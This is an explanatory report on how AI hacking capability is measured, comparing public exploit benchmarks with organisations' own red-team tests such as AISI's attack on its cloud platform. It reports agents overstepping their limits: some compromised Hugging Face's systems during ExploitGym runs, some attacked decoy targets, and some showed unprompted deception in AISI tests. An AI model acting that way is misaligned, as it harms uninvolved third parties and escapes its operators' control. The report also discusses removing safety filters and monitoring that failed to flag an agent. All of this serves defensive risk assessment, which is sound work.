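# Measuring an organisation's cyber risk from AI: private scenarios and public benchmarks

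## Cyber risk from AI and the ways of testing for it

AI models can now carry out much of a cyberattack by themselves. The strongest can find a weakness in one machine, exploit it, and use what they gain to reach the next. AI developers, government institutes and security firms test how well each new model does this, but the people who defend real networks mostly see the results as headlines. When a chief information security officer, the executive responsible for an organisation's computer security, reads that a new model has topped a hacking benchmark, she must decide whether it increases the danger to her own network, and by how much.

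In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an attacker can attempt a whole attack, and AISI had not deliberately built a way through this one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, responded in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), he advised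 organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks unaided. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he cautions against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, meaning one with strong and deliberate defences. The security officer and many others in her position therefore have official advice to redo their risk assessments but no figure to use in them.

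Evaluators also report different results for the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm with its own test suite, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but had no success against "fully hardened targets". AISI's range was also hardened, and the model beat it every time. These findings need not conflict, because each evaluator decides what counts as hardened, where the model starts and how long it may try. The security officer's network differs from both sets of targets.

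### Attackers' AI and the organisation's own

Cyber risk from AI here means the risk that somebody uses AI to get into the organisation's systems and do harm there. This is separate from the risk that the organisation's own AI tools, such as a coding assistant with access to its servers, leak data or break things with no attacker involved. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes cyberattacks as malicious use, and unreliable systems and loss of control as malfunctions.

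The two risks call for different tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's capability to perform an action from its propensity to perform it under the conditions in which it works (an agent is an AI model that acts through software tools). An attacker supplies the bad intention, so the main question about the model he uses is what it can do. For the organisation's own tools, what they tend to do unprompted matters at least as much, and a hacking score does not measure that. A capability test can also reveal propensity. AISI has described cyber capability tests, run with internet access and without the developers' cyber filters, in which models accessed the real developer platform GitHub and showed autonomy and deception that nobody had specifically prompted.

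### Why capability is not risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, start from the usual parts of a risk assessment: what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. A benchmark, they argue, identifies something that could go wrong and supplies part of the answer to how often, since attackers are likelier to use a model that does the job reliably. It leaves open whether attackers will in fact adopt the model and how much harm will follow if they do. For a single organisation the same reasoning fits on one line:

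> expected yearly loss = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds here × loss per success

A serious attempt is one by an attacker with the means and the will to do real damage, unlike the automated probing that internet-facing machines receive all day. Neither public benchmarks nor private scenarios measure how many serious attempts occur. A public benchmark can help estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but only for targets in general. A private scenario, which is a test on the organisation's own systems, can help estimate the chance of success against that organisation and, from what the attacker managed to reach, part of the loss.

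Suppose a new model takes control of twice as many test networks as the last one did. If the organisation's own chance of falling to an attack also doubles, and nothing else changes, its expected loss doubles. If attacks also become so cheap that twice as many people try them, its expected loss quadruples. If the model's new skills concern a kind of system that the organisation does not use, its expected loss does not change. The NCSC, in its assessment of the threat to 2027, expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attackers and a large proportion that are more vulnerable.

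Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, shows how much AI's capabilities can differ from attackers' use of them. By 2024, researchers had shown that language models write effective phishing emails. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing over 2022. An industry group's count fell suddenly in 2023, which the group attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web domains. Writing the emails was probably never what limited phishing. According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, attackers are motivated to adopt a tool by lower costs, larger scale, less need for skill, and a better chance of evading defences.

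There is newer evidence on adoption than that example. Bengio and colleagues found more signs in early 2026 of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real operations, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Neither source gives a rate of attempted attacks on a single firm. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives the NCSC's national figures for the year to August 2026: 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 required the agency's support and 80 were nationally significant. These figures include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. An organisation has to get its own number of attempts from its incident records and from intelligence about who is likely to want what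 it has.

### What goes into a test result

A model is a trained program, and the models considered here take in text and produce text. A model cannot access a network on its own. The software around it, called the scaffold, passes the model's commands to real tools, returns their output, stores a record of earlier steps and supplies the instructions. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task or range.

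A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that the scaffold in a benchmark is only one of many that an attacker might use, and that attackers may build better ones. The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre saw how much the scaffold can matter when teams from nine government organisations used AI to search public government code for weaknesses. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* concludes that the model matters less than how people use it, and that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well when the surrounding design is good. This may not hold for long attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time at Zero Energy and its successors never did, which suggests that the model mattered a great deal there.

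Agents can behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat runs and report a success rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier AISI range, a simulated corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. If runs are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who launches ten has a chance of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, of succeeding at least once. This calculation assumes that nobody notices the failures and shuts the attacker out, which is a strong assumption for a network with competent staff. Still, one serious attempt on an organisation may consist of many runs, so an evaluator's success rate per run can't be used directly as the chance of success in the formula.

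The result also depends on how many tokens a model may use. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and developers charge by the token. Evaluators usually cap the number. For one set of estimates, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens a task; its researchers said that without the cap, success rates would be too high for them to calculate the estimates reliably. On its ranges in April 2026, AISI allowed 100 million tokens and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. With a cap of 2.5 million, the same model would probably have scored zero on the same network instead of getting a perfect score.

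Safeguards can also affect test results. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, separate filters that block them. AISI has these filters switched off in its cyber tests to measure the most a model can do. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark built from web applications and simulated company networks, acknowledges that refusals may lower measured performance when safeguards are left on. An attacker who rents a commercial model has to get round the safeguards, but one who downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and alter, can remove them. Haigh, citing AISI, puts open-weight models four to six months behind the frontier and expects them to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. If he is right, a result with safeguards off in December 2026 is a fair guide to what an attacker will be able to download the following year.

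AISI's ranges give the attacker initial network access from the start, which is easy to miss in a headline. At Zero Energy, a misconfigured router gave the models an even better start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. The overall chance that an attempt succeeds is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of reaching the goal from there. If one serious attempt in ten gains a foothold, a model that always succeeds from the inside succeeds in 10% of attempts. Tests that start inside the network don't measure how often attackers get in. According to NCSC figures reported by ITPro, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, the misuse of valid accounts or remote services.

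The amount of human help a model gets also makes a large difference to the results. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes three ways of using models to look for flaws in AISI's own research platform. A coding agent read the source code; an autonomous agent with an ordinary researcher's access tried to reach data it should not see; and a security researcher steered a model by hand, approving each action. Reading the code produced the most reports of severe flaws but also the most noise, so the method that had looked cheapest took the most human time. The autonomous agent and the steered model both found a real flaw that let an ordinary user reach other users' data.

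At Zero Energy the models worked alone, and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. AISI calls those results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post. That seems right for the models' capability, but it is less clear for their chance of success on a live network. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team was watching and responding.

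### Three approaches, and two meanings of "private"

Organisations can draw on three kinds of test.

| | Public benchmark | Private scenario | Unpublished shared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Researchers, security firms or AI developers | The organisation, alone or with outside testers | A government institute or specialist firm |
| Who sees it | Anyone | The organisation and its testers | The evaluator and its partners; others see results and an outline |
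| What it runs on | A fixed set of published tasks | The organisation's live systems, a staging copy or a replica | Systems the evaluator has built, such as a cyber range |
| What it reports | Scores that anyone can compare across models | Weaknesses found, how far the agent got, what it cost | Success rates, time and cost for each model tested |

Many public benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained hacking puzzles that an agent solves by finding a hidden string called the flag. Outsiders can check these tasks because they are public. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which also sets out a risk model, calls for benchmarks with clear design, scoring and difficulty, ideally open to inspection. In 2026 the strongest models began to outgrow capture-the-flag tasks. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's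 hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that evaluators were still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. His company sells attack testing, so he has an interest in saying so, but even Zero Energy, which came five months later and is far richer than a puzzle, had no real users or cloud services.

AISI's exercise on its research platform was a private scenario. It ran in a staging environment, a separate copy of the live system with no real user data, and its findings also applied to the live system. Zero Energy is an unpublished shared test. AISI has not released the range, but has run three models on it and plans to test other companies' models.

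People use "private" to mean either secret or specific to one organisation, which causes much of the confusion about these tests. Zero Energy is secret, but the company it simulates is fictional. The government teams searched their own departments' code, which was specific to them but already public. AISI's cloud exercise was both secret and specific to one organisation.

Secrecy protects a test against contamination, the presence of its tasks or answers in a model's training data, whether the target is real or invented. To tie a result to one organisation's chance of being breached, the test has to be specific to that organisation's systems, though every detail of them could be public. A security firm that scores models on a secret, invented network avoids contamination but learns nothing specific about its customer's servers. A hospital that tests an agent on a copy of its own systems learns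 a good deal about those systems, but it cannot tell from the result whether its agent is better or worse than one a bank has tried.

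## The case for shared public benchmarks

Public benchmarks would let the hospital and the bank compare their agents on the same tasks. Benchmark developers also argue that outsiders can repeat and correct the results, that a large suite yields enough data for statistics, and that the scores of successive models form a trend. One published score serves thousands of organisations that could never run the test themselves. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) pointed out that government and company evaluators were already testing models on hacking-contest tasks that nobody else could run. The team released everything it had built, although attackers could use it too, arguing that "obscurity can ensure irreproducibility" and that governments lacked systematic evidence about what hacking agents could do.

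### How the main suites work

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human team's time on each task, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, provides an objective measure of difficulty. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) has 200 tasks from a university-level contest organised by students at New York University.

Puzzles leave out much of what makes real software hard to attack, so later suites use vulnerabilities that people had already found and fixed in real programs. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 of them from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a short description of a flaw and the program's code from before the flaw was fixed, and has to write an input that crashes the program. The input counts only if it crashes the old version and not the fixed one, since otherwise the agent may have triggered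 a different flaw.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 web applications, each with a flaw of critical severity on the standard scale. An AI agent receives the application's address and a list of eight kinds of damage, such as reading private files, altering the database or logging in as the administrator. An automatic grader checks whether the agent has done any of them. In one version the agent also receives the flaw's public description, and in the other it has to find the flaw unaided.

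To take control of a program, an attacker who can crash it still has to turn the flaw into an exploit, a working attack that makes the program do something it should never allow, such as running the attacker's own code. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests this step on 898 flaws in ordinary programs, in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and in V8, the engine that runs web pages' scripts in Chrome and Edge. An AI agent starts with the code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw. It has to retrieve a secret that only unauthorised code could reach, and a second AI agent then judges whether the first agent used the intended flaw or an easier one.

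*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 flaws in V8 and also gives them the patch for each flaw. Agents earn marks for 16 steps between reaching the faulty code and running code of the attacker's choice. Ordinary programs check every step using random values that change each time, so grading needs no AI judge.

The table below gives the latest top score found for each suite. The scores dated February 2026 come from the compilation in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026), and the ExploitBench score comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

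| Suite | Tasks | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Latest top score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Puzzle, files, often a target server | The correct flag | 55% (February 2026) |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | Puzzle and files | The correct flag | 22% (February 2026) |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | Description of the flaw, code before the patch | A crash before the patch and none after | 28.9% (February 2026) |
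| CVE-Bench | 40 | Web address, goals, sometimes a description of the flaw | Any one of eight kinds of damage | 13% (2025) |
| ExploitGym | 898 | Code, description, an input that triggers the flaw | The secret, plus an AI judge's approval | 17.5%, Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) |
| ExploitBench | 41 | Code, description, the patch | Automatic checks of 16 steps | 100%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

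The first four scores are out of date. They predate Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Astra, and in May 2026 ExploitGym already described frontier models as strong on many of the earlier suites. The oldest score is CVE-Bench's 13%, with five attempts allowed at each task. Zhuo and colleagues were apparently still listing the same result a year later, as 12.5% (5 of 40 tasks).

### One task from prompt to score

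In the Cybench task MOTP, the target is a small website whose login page requires one-time passwords. The agent has to capture the flag on that site. Its prompt lists eight files, which are a copy of the site's code with a dummy string in place of the flag. The real flag is on a server that the agent can reach only over the network.

The agent works on a Linux machine with security tools installed. In each round it writes notes on what it has learned and what it plans to do, then gives one command for the scaffold to run. In the 2024 experiments the agent had at most 15 rounds and could see only its prompt and the last three rounds. The site has two flaws, and the agent has to find both in the code and use them together against the live server to read the flag. A program then compares the agent's submitted answer with the correct string and awards 1 or 0.

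An agent that scores zero on a task may have got nowhere or failed at the last step, so Zhang and colleagues added intermediate questions about where the flaws are and what kind they are. In one run with these questions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered four of the five questions for the MOTP task, including the last, which asks for the flag. The main Cybench score is the percentage of the 40 tasks that an agent solves without this help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in 2024, at 17.5%, or seven tasks. No model solved a task unaided that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

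### What shared tasks make possible

Seven tasks out of 40 is thin evidence. If a suite's tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the usual 95% margin of error on a score is

> margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n the number of tasks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cybench the margin is about 12 percentage points either way, so the test could not establish that it was better than GPT-4o, which solved five tasks. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview happened to get the same score, 17.5%, but on 898 tasks, and the margin there is about 2.5 points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because many of the flaws come from the same programs and resemble one another.

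Giving every model the same tasks sharpens the comparison further. Mythos Preview solved 157 of ExploitGym's tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. They had 91 in common, so Mythos Preview alone solved 66 and GPT-5.5 alone solved 29. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. This compares whole agents rather than just models, since each model ran in its own developer's scaffold and Mythos Preview received some extra instructions. But two organisations that each tried one model on their own network could not make this calculation.

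Partial marks give some warning of what models may soon be able to do. In ExploitBench's main test in May 2026, GPT-5.5 ran its own code through none of the 41 flaws, so a pass-or-fail test would have scored it zero. The step-by-step marks show that it triggered 27 of them and, on 13, gained limited control inside the sandbox that V8 uses to contain damage. Mythos Preview, which was not yet on general release, triggered 37 and ran its own code through 18. Lee and Brumley took the gap between the two models as an indicator of where public models would go next. Less than four months later, OpenAI reported a perfect score for Astra.

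Scores are comparable only within a suite, though. With V8's standard defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 flaws in ExploitBench (44%) but only 17 of 185 V8 flaws in ExploitGym (9%). ExploitBench gives the agent the patch and counts the best of three runs. In ExploitGym, the agent had no patch and one attempt of up to two hours, and the team switched the defences on only for flaws the agent had already exploited without them. The flaws also differ between the suites, so it would be misleading to quote either percentage as Mythos Preview's ability to attack browsers.

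Publishing the tasks is not enough to make a result repeatable, because an exploit that works today may fail after a routine update to some component. Lee and Brumley therefore fixed the date of every component in their test machines, and published the code and full transcripts for publicly released models. Open tasks also attract corrections. When agents in CyberGym crashed programs that should have been safe, Wang and colleagues traced 18 cases to patches that had never fully fixed the flaw, and replaced the faulty entries.

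Outsiders can also dispute how a public benchmark is scored. Lee and Brumley argue that ExploitGym's check on V8 accepts ways of running code that a remote attacker would not have, although they think it is the better choice for counting how many flaws allow any code to run. They also object in principle to AI judges. The ExploitGym team had compared its judges with human experts on 58 runs. The GPT-5.5 judge matched the experts on all 58 and the Claude Opus 4.6 judge on 56, which suggests the judging is a smaller problem than the choice of what to accept.

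Models are harder to share than benchmark tasks. Testing Mythos Preview on both exploit suites required Anthropic's cooperation, and nobody without access to the model could have checked its scores in May.

Supporters also point out that organisations can use public benchmarks without bearing the full expense of building and running them. Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours of skilled work to set up and solve each of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks, or between 200 and 960 hours in total, and anyone can now use the benchmark for free. Running benchmarks has become more expensive. In 2025 a full run of CyberGym cost about $3,000 for a leading model, and its builders offer a subset of 300 tasks for smaller budgets. At the average costs reported in May 2026, ExploitGym's 898 tasks came to about $31,000 with GPT-5.5, and three runs at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws came to about $25,000 with Mythos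 Preview, compared with less than $100 with the cheapest model tested. Few small firms will spend that much, but they don't have to, because the developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have all reported CyberGym results in the documents they publish with new models.

Anyone who runs these suites also needs to contain the agents. According to OpenAI, agents working on ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. OpenAI later surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoy targets to see whether models would attack those instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, attacked decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

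### What 100% still measures

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score at or near the maximum, so it can no longer rank them. Astra saturated ExploitBench within four months of the benchmark's publication.

OpenAI did not explain how it counted the 100%. Lee and Brumley count a flaw as beaten if a model succeeds in any of three runs, and on the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview beat, it typically succeeded in two of the three. If OpenAI counted in the same way, Astra could have a perfect score and still fail in many single runs. A score of 41 out of 41 also would not guarantee success on the next flaw, because a model that fails on 7% of similar flaws would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. OpenAI, which sells the model, reported the score itself, so it belongs with the developer-reported scores that *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian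 Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) keeps apart from those a third party has verified.

Even so, the result shows that a model given a known flaw in V8 and its patch can now build a working exploit against the engine's normal defences, and can do so across many kinds of flaw. This was still an open question in May. The work takes skill, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. Mythos Preview's runs cost about $204 each.

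A saturated suite is still useful for measuring weaker and cheaper models. In May, the Chinese model GLM 5.1 gained limited control on three of the 41 flaws and never got out of the sandbox. Defenders have good reason to watch for the date when a freely downloadable model reaches 100%, and the old suite will show this as well as any new one. Once several models pass, they can also be compared on price. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* made this comparison using the institute's own unpublished tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

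Astra is at the top of ExploitBench's scale, so nobody can tell from the benchmark how far its ability extends past these 41 flaws, or whether its successor is better. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, so it built an internal version with 20 newly disclosed V8 flaws. Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did on these flaws and used far fewer tokens. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in an exploit.

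Saturation also has a slower effect that weakens the argument from comparability. Leading developers stop publishing scores on tests their models have mastered. Agarwal and Jain found that the Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU, an old test of general knowledge, but that none of the four frontier models in their survey had a reported score. If the same happens to ExploitBench, smaller developers will keep reporting results that nobody can compare with those of frontier models.

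### Replacing suites in the open

Supporters accept that benchmarks become less useful over time, and they propose retiring old ones, correcting errors as people find them, and publishing replacements. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is one such replacement, published a year after CyberGym by a team that included several of the same researchers. It has 920 flaws from 139 projects, and the agent has to discover each flaw, demonstrate it and write the patch. An automated process turns public records of flaws into tasks. Lee and Brumley likewise wrote a program that builds a test environment from a flaw's reference number. Zhuo and colleagues also want benchmarks to cover more skills. Early in 2026 they found no suite that tested how agents chain several exploits together or keep control of machines they have taken over.

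Refreshing a benchmark with new tasks is practical for tests of single flaws, since new flaws appear all the time and software can do most of the work of turning them into tasks. It is harder for attacks on whole networks, such as AISI's ranges, because people have to design each one. Keeping tasks fresh also conflicts with publishing them safely. CyberGym admits a flaw only when its patch is at least three months old, so that the suite does not give attackers current flaws. By then, a new model's training data may include the patch and discussions of it.

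OpenAI's replacement provided fresh tasks, but the company described it as internal, and outsiders who cannot obtain it cannot check the results. Scores from a new suite also cannot be compared with earlier scores unless somebody runs a few of the same models on both the old and new versions. Otherwise, a fall from 100% to 40% could mean harder tasks or a worse model. Running those models on both versions takes little work compared with building the suite.

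### What an organisation can infer

If the hacking benchmark that Astra topped is ExploitBench, the security officer can draw a conclusion about patching. The test starts from a published patch, which an attacker also has on the day Google fixes Chrome. In the runs where Mythos Preview escaped V8's sandbox, it took about two hours on average. If her company takes three weeks to update its browsers, an attacker with such a model has ample time to build an exploit. The attacker would still have to get past a second sandbox that Chrome places around V8, which ExploitBench does not test. Lee and Brumley also did not grade whether an exploit works reliably on versions other than the one tested, or whether it evades security software. They warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks.

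She can also estimate who will have the ability, and when. ExploitGym's scores come from models with their safety filters off. When the researchers turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, most of them before the agent had run any commands. For now, the highest scores therefore apply to people who have approved access or can get round the filters. Haigh expects open-weight models to catch up with Astra during 2027, and AISI's July 2026 measurements suggest a narrower window. The best open-weight models then matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that lag holds, a downloadable model with Astra's September abilities would appear between January and April. AISI measured the lag on its own tests, and it cautions that the result does not predict whether open-weight models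 will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. She can use these dates to plan a budget, but she should not treat them as a forecast.

ExploitGym also contains evidence about defences that she can use. It reran every task that an agent had solved, this time with standard protections on, such as randomising where a program sits in memory. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. She can't assume the same proportions for her own servers, but the protections clearly help, and any old system that has them turned off deserves attention.

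None of this measures how likely an attack on her own network is to succeed. CyberGym covers memory errors in programs written in C and C++, and ExploitGym leaves out Windows, iOS and Android. Four routes account for most of the NCSC's incidents at large organisations, and the six suites include anything similar to only one of them, public-facing applications, mainly in CVE-Bench. A company that patches its software well but handles passwords carelessly might learn little about its main weakness even if every score in the table rose.

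A low score doesn't show that the risk is low, either. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, fewer than the 15 solved by the older Opus 4.6, in large part because it often decided early that a flaw was unusable and stopped. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks well after the usual two-hour limit. Wang and colleagues also count an ExploitGym task as solved only if the exploit uses the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 captured the secret in 210 tasks, but it used a different flaw in 90 of them, so its official score is 120. Counting only the assigned flaw makes comparisons between models fair, but 210 is the more relevant number for the security officer because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

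## The case for testing in an organisation's own environment

A security officer has to test her own company to find out which flaws work against it. An intruder who controls one employee's laptop looks for a password left in a script, an account with more rights than its owner needs, or a server that trusts every machine on its network. People in the organisation created these openings, so two firms can run identical, fully patched software and still differ greatly in how far an intruder would get because of how each is set up, which a shared test cannot reproduce.

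The argument is easier to weigh when written out for a single route through a network:

> chance that a route works = chance that every opening on it exists here × chance that the model uses them all × chance that nobody stops it in time

A benchmark gives evidence about the middle term. Suppose a route needs five openings and a model can use each one 90% of the time. If all five exist and nobody intervenes, the model gets through in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of attempts. A better model that can use each opening 99% of the time gets through in 95%. If a firm has closed one of the openings, both models always fail on that route, although the better one may find another. Estimating the first and last terms requires examining the organisation itself.

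The Government Cyber Coordination Centre gave a similar reason for trying frontier models on real government code. It wrote that a high benchmark score "does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities". The Centre did not compare its own results with benchmark scores, so this is informed opinion rather than a finding. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the Zero Energy results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, the staff who watch a network for intruders. An organisation that has such a team can find out what the team notices by testing in its own environment.

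### AISI attacks its own platform

AISI's cloud exercise of July 2026 is the most complete published example of this kind of testing. AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks on it and used several frontier models. They attacked a staging copy of AISI's research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy had the same defences and detection tools as the live system.

The assumed attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine. This could be someone who had stolen a researcher's login, or a dishonest member of staff. The attacker aimed to gain extra permissions, reach other researchers' data and steal credentials.

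AISI ranked its three methods by how much human work each needed before it produced anything. Code review needed the least, since an engineer only had to give a commercial coding agent the source code and ask for a security review. The autonomous attack required engineers to build a test first in Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for evaluating models. Steering a model by hand needed a security researcher throughout to follow the best leads while the model kept searching. AISI did not publish how many hours each method took.

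The autonomous agent and the steered model both found the same flaw in how the platform kept its users apart. An attack that exploited it took five independent steps and required no mistake by the victim. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the chain of steps once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

The tokens for all the models together cost less than £1,000, almost certainly a small part of the real cost. Four people working for two weeks at an assumed £400 a day each would cost £16,000, before counting the time to fix anything. The £150 is more useful as a rough guide to an attacker's costs, since someone with a stolen login would not have to pay for the time AISI's engineers spent checking the other reports. The attacker would still need a capable model and some skill in setting it up.

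Testing on its own systems was also the only way for AISI to learn how well its monitoring worked. A basic commercial alerting product did not treat any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and has sensors on individual machines, flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected network traffic. An organisation with only the basic product could have lost data to the same attack without receiving an alert. AISI does not say whether the better alerts came early enough for someone to stop the agent, or whether a more patient agent could have avoided them.

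### Why the easiest method took the most expert time

Code review took the most human time because its results were noisy. The models rated the severity of their own findings, and an experienced engineer found that many of those labelled "high" or "critical" were less serious than that or impossible to exploit. Some described deliberate trade-offs by AISI. In other cases, the model had not checked for a safeguard elsewhere in the code that already dealt with the problem.

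Rejecting a report of this kind takes someone who knows why the system was built the way it was, usually one of the most senior and busiest people. A junior analyst can confirm that the model has described a line of code correctly, but may not know that a rule elsewhere in the system makes it harmless. An agent that attacks the running copy does some of this checking itself. It has nothing to report if a safeguard blocks the attack, while reading another user's file shows that the flaw is real. AISI found that the methods requiring more human work at the start gave more conclusive results.

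The size of this effect is hard to judge because AISI did not publish the hours involved, but another project did. The security firm Forescout used Claude models to search ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. According to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026), the automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80. The system produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates, so each candidate took about 15 minutes to check on average. The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300. At an assumed $100 an hour, the validation would cost about $8,000. Neither the model cost nor the validation cost includes building the system.

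This was still far quicker than Forescout's earlier project of the same kind, which took roughly nine months of manual analysis. The comparison is loose, because the earlier project covered 14 stacks, including seven of the ten in the new one. Even with the time saved, a company that budgets only for tokens will have far too few experts to work through the findings.

### The government pilot

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre tried code review on a much larger scale. In a pilot it described in June 2026, teams from nine organisations met in person every week for a month. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, which is about £32 a finding or £1,400 an organisation. The Centre did not publish staff costs.

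It gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. The teams spent most of their engineering effort on triage, which meant deciding which findings were real and which to deal with first. One team passed each repository through six AI stages, with each agent checking and challenging the previous one's work. One agent lowered a finding's rating after establishing that a backup mechanism existed. A person then checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed, and removed the remaining false positives.

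Another team began with conventional scanners, which look for known patterns of bad code. In the first stage after scanning, a model read the source code, using the scanners' output as leads. The second stage tried to join separate findings into a route an attacker could follow, and the third tested whether each finding was viable. Another department had already audited hundreds of its services, and it turned the lessons into five sets of reusable instructions so that any staff member could repeat the audit consistently.

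The findings included flaws that could have let outsiders bypass logins, read data or run their own code. The most serious flaw was in the automation around a key digital service. An outsider with no special access could have run code on the machine that processed changes to the service's software, and might then have stolen its secrets and altered the software. The organisations fixed every critical weakness, and the Centre saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407 findings.

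That total is hard to interpret, though, because the Centre does not say how many findings were critical or how many were new, and other controls already compensated for some of them. It also warned that finding a flaw does not fix it, since every finding had to join departments' existing queue of repairs. The time those repairs take matters too. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan credits a separate central monitoring service with helping to cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

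The pilot also covered the easier part of the government's software, its public code. This code had already been checked extensively before publication, and teams could send it to an AI company with little further review. The Centre planned a second phase with more departments and closed-source systems. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credited two pilots with helping to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* reports that the total had passed 1,300 across 18 departments by 1 December, and calls the programme Project Dromos. The most serious flaw published from Project Dromos resembles the one the Centre had described in June, so the programmes probably overlap.

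Neither statement distinguishes closed-source code from public code or shows whether the second phase found different kinds of problems. The average rose from 45 findings per organisation to about 72 per department, possibly because the later departments had weaker software, or because the teams searched more of it with better models.

### Cloudflare and curl

Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. In May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Two of these defenders published their own accounts and reached very different conclusions about the model.

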